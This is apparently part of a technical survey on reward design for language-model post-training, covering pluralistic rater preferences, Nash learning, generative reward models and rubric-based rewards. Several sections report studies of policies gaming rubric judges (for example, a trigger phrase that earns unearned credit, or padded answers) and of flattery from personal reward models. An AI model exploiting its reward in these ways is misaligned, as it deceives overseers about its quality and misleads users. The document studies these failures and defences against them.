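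A more diverse pool of raters cannot fix this if the answers they compare are all alike. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four independent answers to a request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers at once that represented diverse values raised the figure to 60%. They then fine-tuned policies toward particular values on each kind of data. The independent answers barely changed the policies, while policies trained on the diverse answers beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment tests whether a policy can be trained toward a value, not whether people liked the outcome.

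In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate the same answers to gender-related prompts. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. But models trained on women's ratings were only about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on ratings from different political or ethnic groups made a difference of about 5 points in emotional awareness.

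The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings had a larger effect. Toxicity fell by 24.2 points when they trained on every rating, 22.9 when they used the average rating, 15.8 when they used the majority's rating, and 3.9 when they kept only answers on which all raters agreed. Using every rating provides about three times as many training examples as using one per answer, but this cannot explain why averaging did nearly as well. However, a language model measured the toxicity, and a less toxic policy does not necessarily represent its raters better.

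Demographic groups do not always show visible differences in their ratings. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose between two ways of acting in everyday situations. Their tendency to favor actions that showed a particular trait was consistent across demographic groups. This result is compatible with that of Ali and colleagues because they deliberately chose prompts about a contentious subject. Elle (2025) found in *Reward Model Perspectives* that existing reward models poorly matched the opinions of several demographic groups on such subjects, and that prompting a reward model to take a group's perspective was not enough to correct this.

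### Keeping one score for everybody

Despite these results, developers can still have good reason to use a single score. It takes few resources, is trained on every comparison, and suits answers that have to be the same for everyone, such as a public notice. Averaging also has theoretical support. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under certain assumptions about rational choice, social choices that respect people's preferences must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. But RLHF approximates that sum only when comparisons reflect how strongly people feel.

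As with longer answers, optimizing with a small β can turn a 60–40 preference among raters into a policy that almost always writes the more popular answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form preference collapse and trace it to how the KL penalty works. The problem arises even if the reward model predicts the 60–40 split exactly, so a larger β would help the minority but a more accurate reward model would not.

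### Separate policies for groups and users

If two equally large groups want opposite answers, a policy that can't tell them apart satisfies people half the time on average. Knowing which group a person belongs to lets it satisfy everyone. For example, a chatbot could tell low-income students about the Pell Grant and leave it out for others.

People belong to many groups at once, and ten overlapping groups allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many to train a separate policy for each. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes training one policy that takes each user's groups as input. This method gives every group the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, and the guarantee improves when a group's members share a favorite answer. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups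 but quickly as groups get smaller. For a group that makes up 5% of raters, a developer needs about 20 times as many comparisons in total to get the same accuracy as for the whole population.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single coffee would have given members 8% more utility than the method's policy did (an average distortion of 1.08). Under Nash learning, it would have given them 28% more (an average distortion of 1.28). Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing text.

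Group membership also reflects individual views only roughly. Within each of the groups that Ali and colleagues studied, raters' agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer could train a reward model for each user, but few people provide enough data. The median rater in the Meta dataset made 67 comparisons, even though the raters were paid.

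Personal reward models might also increase flattery. Suppose that 20% of raters hold a false belief and choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, while the others choose that answer 30% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 40% of comparisons overall, so a shared reward model scores the correction higher. A personal model for someone who holds the belief would score the agreeing answer about 1.4 points higher than the correction. This is a serious concern because people in experiments prefer flattering advice. Researchers could test it by training personal and shared reward models on the same users' choices and measuring how often each resulting policy endorses those users' mistakes. In the meantime, a developer could personalize tone and length but use a shared score for factual accuracy.

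### Comparing answers without scoring them

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. This model can represent the cycle among the three jokes because it does not have to score each joke separately.

Training is set up as a game in which two policies each write an answer and a preference model estimates how often each would win. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat on average. Developers can approximate it through self-play, by training the policy against its own answers. If the policy writes joke A too often, joke C, which usually beats A, wins most of its contests and becomes more probable. The balanced solution is to write each of the three jokes a third of the time.

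The best argument for Nash learning is its distortion bound, which holds for any reference policy and any choice of pairs. But it can be harsher on minorities than the Borda count. In the example with five raters, it would always write A, which two of them like least. It would also choose X in the first example, despite the average loss of 1.4, because it also learns only how often people prefer one answer to another. It takes more computation too, since 16 answers form 120 pairs but need only 16 scores. In the coffee experiment, which measured results for groups, Nash learning did worse than the method that used group membership.

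### Settling the conflict before collecting comparisons

Some disagreements are about the rules, such as whether coverage or accuracy mattered more in the wedding-dress summaries, and a developer can settle these in advance with a written rule. People can inspect and argue about a written rule, whereas the priorities inside a reward model are hard to see.

The measurements of hidden context offer some support for this approach. Scores were more consistent when all raters followed the same instruction than when the data mixed two instructions. But a rule that is too simple is risky. The reward model trained only on harmlessness had an accuracy on helpfulness no better than chance.

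Ali and colleagues criticize fixed principles, such as those in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, because such principles may impose a narrow set of values on everyone. The people who write the rules decide whose preferences count, as do the people who recruit raters. Rules also work better for some disagreements than others. A developer can forbid a chatbot to invent facts to please a user, but no rule will settle whether a joke about a pelican should be dry or silly.

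## Using written judgments and rubrics in place of a single learned score

Developers can build written rules into the reward instead of only giving them to raters. A language model judges each of the policy's answers against the rules, and software turns its judgments into a score. Reinforcement learning still needs one number per answer, but people can read the judgments behind that number, whereas a scalar reward model outputs only the number.

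### Where human judgment enters

A generative reward model learns from comparisons, as a scalar one does, but writes a judgment before it gives a score or a choice. In a rubric, human judgment goes into the criteria and their weights. For example, physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. A reference answer reflects the judgment of whoever wrote or selected it. For AI feedback from written principles, people write general rules and a language model uses them to judge answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI does this with one fixed set of principles for all tasks, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues note in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

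In most of the experiments described below, language models rather than people wrote the rubrics or the reference answers. A developer who works this way may need no new human judgments, but the reward then depends on the preferences and biases that those models acquired in earlier training.

### A generative reward model, step by step

StepFun's reward model for Step 3.5 Flash, which compares answers with a fixed reference, is a generative one. It would score a joke about pelicans as follows:

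1. The reward model reads the request, the reference joke and the policy's joke.
2. It reasons in writing about which joke is better. It might note that the policy's joke explains its own pun.
3. It gives a confidence score, say 1.2, that the policy's joke wins.
4. Software converts the score into a win probability using the Bradley-Terry model. Here sigmoid(1.2) ≈ 0.77, so the reward is 0.77.

StepFun takes its length penalty off the confidence score. If an overlong joke loses 0.5, its reward falls to sigmoid(0.7) ≈ 0.67.

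Comparing eight answers with a fixed reference takes only eight comparisons, whereas comparing them all with one another would take 28. However, the reward flattens out once the policy is much better than the reference. Answers with confidence scores of −0.5 and 0.5 get rewards 0.24 apart, but those with scores of 3 and 4 get rewards only 0.03 apart. Replacing the reference with a better answer from time to time would restore the difference.

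StepFun built the reward model by fine-tuning its own supervised model on judging prompts, then training it with reinforcement learning on comparisons, using the same kind of loss as for a scalar reward model. A reward model can make the correct choice through bad reasoning. Lai and colleagues found this more often in the reward model whose policy collapsed. StepFun therefore added another model, MetaRM, which lowers the reward model's training reward when its reasoning is flawed. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that over 200 training steps on an internal model, the version with MetaRM did 0.5% to 3% better on every benchmark.

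### Scoring jokes with a rubric

A rubric divides one large judgment into smaller questions. For the pelican task, a developer might write four criteria and give a negative weight to something the joke should avoid. A language model then answers yes or no for each joke:

| Criterion | Weight | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is about a pelican | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
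| Has a surprising punchline | 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has fewer than fifty words | 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains its own punchline | −2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.5** | **0.7** | **1.0** | **0.8** |

Mahmoud and colleagues combine the verdicts with a formula that, ignoring the minus signs on the weights, amounts to

reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / sum of all weights

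Joke A gets 2 points for the pelican, 1 for its length and 2 for not explaining itself, so its reward is 5/10, or 0.5. The mean of the four rewards is 0.75, so GRPO makes jokes C and D more probable and jokes A and B less probable.

Joke D is about a heron, so this update encourages the policy to ignore the request. Raising the weight of the pelican criterion above 3 would put joke D below joke B. The developer could also make the criterion a requirement, so that any joke without a pelican scores zero.

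*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an automatic check is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that code can decide. A rubric can therefore combine automatic checks with a language model's judgments. In the example, a program could count the words and the model could judge the punchline. Developers can also choose between automatic checks and rubrics for each prompt. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one team used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, which worked better than using either alone.

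Yes-or-no verdicts lose information, such as how surprising a punchline is, but finer grades are not always better. StepFun's judge for research reports could grade a criterion as "partially satisfied", and this grade often didn't match experts' preferences. StepFun converted the three grades into two reward levels and found that training converged faster.

### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

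Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand is expensive. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write rubrics and another to judge with them. They call the pair Rubric-ARM.

Both copies of the model, the rubric writer and the judge, first learned to imitate synthetic examples and then took turns training with reinforcement learning. While the rubric writer stayed fixed, the judge received a reward for choosing the answer that the dataset marked as preferred, plus a bonus for addressing every criterion. While the judge stayed fixed, the writer received a reward if its rubric led the judge to the preferred answer. The model therefore learns which criteria matter from the dataset's preferences, so nobody has to state them.

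Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 on ten tests of judging. The same base model scored 58.9 when Xu and colleagues only prompted it to write a rubric and judge, and an earlier rubric writer and judge trained only by imitation scored 70.1. Training the writer before the judge lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4, probably because an unskilled judge gives the writer misleading rewards. On a separate benchmark of creative and other writing, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2, against 60.3 for the earlier pair. This was the best result among the models compared, but Rubric-ARM still makes many errors in the kind of judgment that rubrics are supposed to improve.

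Judging each pair five times and taking the majority vote raised the average on the ten tests from 74.8 to 76.2 but used about five times the computation. If the five votes were independent and each was right 75% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, so the votes evidently share many mistakes, as human raters' judgments do.

Longer reasoning does not guarantee accuracy either. RM-R1, a generative reward model of about the same size that reasons at length, took 260 seconds to judge 100 examples and averaged 61.7 on the ten tests. Rubric-ARM took 34 seconds, including writing the rubrics. The models also differ in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning length.

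Xu and colleagues then used Rubric-ARM to choose the better answer in each pair from a 7-billion-parameter policy, and trained the policy on those choices with DPO. The policy's average on two chat benchmarks, both scored by language models, rose from 41.0 to 51.7. A scalar reward model had raised the same policy to 47.9, but that figure comes from an earlier paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap. With GRPO, Rubric-ARM raised the average on chat and instruction-following tests from 46.8 to 55.4, while RM-R1 reached 52.3. On creative writing, the DPO policy scored 39.0, almost the same as a policy trained with the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which scored 38.8.

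### Comparing stories one criterion at a time

Several answers can get the same rubric score even when one is clearly better. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Rubric Curriculum RL* by comparing answers under each criterion. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction and used a frozen copy of the same model as the judge, assuming it could recognize better stories than it usually wrote.

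For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories and the judge compares every pair. A story's reward under one criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest. At step 250, with three criteria in use, a story that beats six others on the newest criterion and three and four others on the earlier ones has a reward of

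0.5 × 6/7 + 0.25 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 4/7 ≈ 0.68

The researchers chose the interval of 100 steps based on an experiment in which they trained policies on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Adding a new criterion at that point redirects training before optimizing for the earlier one does much harm.

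The next table separates the effect of the pairwise comparisons from that of introducing criteria gradually. The health rubrics had 13 general criteria, introduced every 50 steps.

| Reward | Wins against original model, fiction | Gain on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | – |
| Gradual rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
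| Gradual rubric, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Pairwise comparisons accounted for most of the improvement in fiction, while the gradual rubric accounted for most of it in health. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easy to score without a second answer for comparison, whereas the quality of a plot is harder to judge that way.

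The language model GPT-5.2 judged the fiction results in the table. Three professional annotators also compared 500 pairs each and preferred the trained policy's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, which is good evidence that the stories improved. However, the annotators did not see stories from a policy trained on a fixed rubric, so the evidence that the new method is better than a fixed rubric comes only from language models' judgments. Those judgments also differed on how much the policy improved over the original model. On another writing benchmark, the trained policy beat the original 69.3% of the time according to GPT-5.2 and 59.2% according to Claude 4.5 Opus. Claude's separate rubric scores for the policy fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0.

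The method needs many judgments. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so judging each pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons for one prompt, and 16 stories would take 1,560. Motwani and colleagues suggest running a tournament among the answers instead of comparing every pair.

### Turning a reference answer into checks

StepFun uses a reference answer as an opponent for the policy's answers. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, instead turn it into a list of automatic checks. Before training, a language model picks out the reference's key points and a few keywords for each, and writes short programs that test its style, such as its length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score. For each key point, the content score is

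length of longest keyword sequence shared in order / length of longer keyword list

Suppose the reference joke has one key point with the keywords "pelican", "restaurant" and "bill". A joke that contains just two of these, "pelican" and "bill", in that order, scores 2/3. A funnier joke about a pelican that plays the trumpet scores 1/3, because it contains only the first keyword. Jiang and colleagues use up to three references and keep the best match for each key point, which helps only if one of them has a similar idea.

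These checks suit answers that have to contain certain information. For example, a reply to a dangerous request may need to explain the risk, refuse and offer a safer alternative. The checks took only 0.71% more computation than assigning random rewards, because no language model runs as a judge during training. But a policy could earn the full content score by putting the right keywords into false sentences.

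### Learning from the judge's criticism

The methods above reduce a written judgment to a number and discard the text. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also give the text to the policy. When nearly all of its answers to a prompt fail, the policy reads the failed answers with the judge's criticism and writes new ones. If a new answer succeeds, it replaces a failed one in the group that GRPO learns from. Without this replacement, every answer in the group might have a reward of zero, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

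On five benchmarks, this raised the average for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 50.2, compared with 40.9 for the best alternative. For Qwen-3-8B, the gain over the best alternative was smaller, from 67.1 to 69.3. The alternatives include three simpler ways of using the same training judge:

| Reward from the training judge | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.3 | 54.0 |
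| One score from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Comparison with a reference answer from GPT-4o | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10, guided by a rubric | 40.1 | 67.1 |

The rubric was clearly better than a bare score but no better than a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the references and judged all these results, which may have favored policies that learned to match its style.

### How policies exploit judges and rubrics

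*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random error

The bias might favor long answers, flattery or answers that claim to have met the requirements. A policy can raise its score by improving its answers or by exploiting the bias, and training rewards both equally. If the judge in the pelican example marks any joke ending in "Plot twist!" as surprising, adding those words to joke A raises its reward from 0.5 to 1.0.

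Mahmoud and colleagues measured this kind of exploitation on medical and science questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

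The weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it was required to state, or was just on the right topic. A criterion such as "names the drug and its main side effect" is therefore safer split in two.

A stronger judge cannot make up for a rubric that omits part of what makes an answer good. After the policy was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers had improved by 1.07 points in completeness but fallen by 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

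The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could be wrong. With these weights, a policy can raise its score by adding material, and the trained policy's answers became longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not rerun the training with different weights, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

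Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured for scalar reward models. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 score its answers to HealthBench's hardest questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

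### Attempts to prevent gaming

Yang and colleagues try to reduce this exploitation by randomly leaving out some of each rubric's criteria at every training step. If they leave out the criterion for a surprising punchline, adding "Plot twist!" to joke A doesn't change its score at that step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

With about half the criteria missing at each step, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The peak scores hardly changed, so stopping the ordinary run at the right time would have worked about as well. The method mainly reduces the damage from training too long. When Motwani and colleagues tried something similar on creative writing, the policy's win rate against the original model rose from 57.5%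 to 65.7% on one benchmark and fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

To find a stopping point without a stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the policy's prompt and have it write answers. They then calculate how probable those answers are when the policy does not see the rubric:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without rubric − log-probability per token with rubric)

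The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap's highest value came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's score rose almost to the end, so it did not indicate when the panel's score peaked. However, the gap measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it cannot detect what the rubric omits.

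Developers can also repair a rubric before training starts, as in *RubricArmor* (2026). For example, they could write obviously bad answers that meet every criterion, then add criteria until those answers score poorly. As with adversarial examples for scalar reward models, this should remove the faults that developers find, but not necessarily those that the policy later learns to exploit.

### Are these rewards harder to game than a scalar score?

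Jiang and colleagues come closest to comparing reward types under equal optimization. They ran GRPO on the same 10,000 prompts with each of three rewards: a leading scalar reward model, rubrics graded by GPT-4o-mini, and their own reference-based checks. The table shows averages over five benchmarks of open-ended tasks.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter policy | 7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
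| Base model | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Imitation of 100,000 example answers | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Scalar reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Rubrics graded by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reference-based checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The rubrics did no better than the scalar reward model. GPT-4o-mini is the weak judge that policies exploited in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, so a stronger judge might have done better. The reference-based checks scored higher, but GPT-4o-mini had written the references, and a related OpenAI model scored at least one of the benchmarks. These are only final scores, so they do not show how soon quality would fall under each reward if training continued.

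In earlier results that Xu and colleagues reproduce, a policy trained with DPO on a language-model judge's choices, without a rubric, averaged 39.4 on two chat benchmarks, slightly below the original model's 41.0. The average was 44.1 when the feedback came from a checklist for each prompt, and 47.9 when it came from a scalar reward model. Specific criteria seem to make a language model's judgments more useful, but a scalar reward model can still work better.

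Language models judged most of these results, which weakens them as evidence about what people want. Suppose true quality rises by 8 points during training, and the training judge's mistakes add another 12 points to its score. An evaluator that makes half of those mistakes will measure a gain of 14 points, almost twice the real one. An evaluator from a different company reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, three commercial models were all far more likely than people to favor answers that agreed with the user.

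The evidence that policies exploit rubrics is somewhat stronger. As Yang and colleagues point out, a constant bias in the evaluator would shift all its scores equally, so it could not make them fall while the training judge's scores rise. The panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues also agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another on similar tasks. But that check covered individual criteria, not overall quality. People might have penalized the trained policy's long answers less than the panel did, since raters often prefer longer answers.

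Rubrics and written judgments can be gamed, and no experiment described here shows that they resist it better than a scalar reward model does. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same policy, one against each kind of reward, until quality falls, and having people judge the answers throughout training. For now, the best reason to use a rubric is that a developer can read it, find the criterion that a policy is exploiting and rewrite that criterion. With a scalar reward model, the developer has to collect new comparisons and hope that retraining corrects the error.

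### Choosing a method

The choice between a rubric and a single learned score depends partly on whether people can say what makes an answer good. Experts can list the requirements for medical advice. A list of criteria for jokes may miss what makes people laugh, so comparisons are probably still the better source of information about humor.

Price matters because training requires many judgments. Yang and colleagues give the price of GPT-4o-mini as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a judge reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 for each judgment, a million judgments cost about $750 with GPT-4o-mini and $16,500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is why developers often train with a weak judge and use a strong one only for occasional checks.

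| Source of the reward | Suitable tasks | What people provide | Cost per judgment | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Matters of taste, such as humor | Many comparisons | Very low, since the model writes nothing | Overrates unfamiliar answers and gives no reasons |
| Generative reward model | Answers that take reasoning to judge | Comparisons | One written judgment, or several with voting | Makes the right choice for the wrong reason |
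| Rubric with a score for each answer | Expert work with requirements that people can list | Experts to write or check criteria | About $0.001 to $0.02 in the example above | Rewards long answers that cover every item, including false claims |
| Rubric with pairwise comparisons | Fiction and other work that is hard to score alone | A short list of criteria | 28 comparisons per criterion for eight answers | Depends on the judge's taste and becomes expensive with more answers |
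| Keyword and style checks from a reference answer | Answers that must contain certain information | Good example answers | Almost nothing during training | Gives low scores to good answers that take a different approach |
| AI feedback from written principles | General rules of conduct | Agreement on the rules | One judgment by a language model | Passes on the judge's biases |
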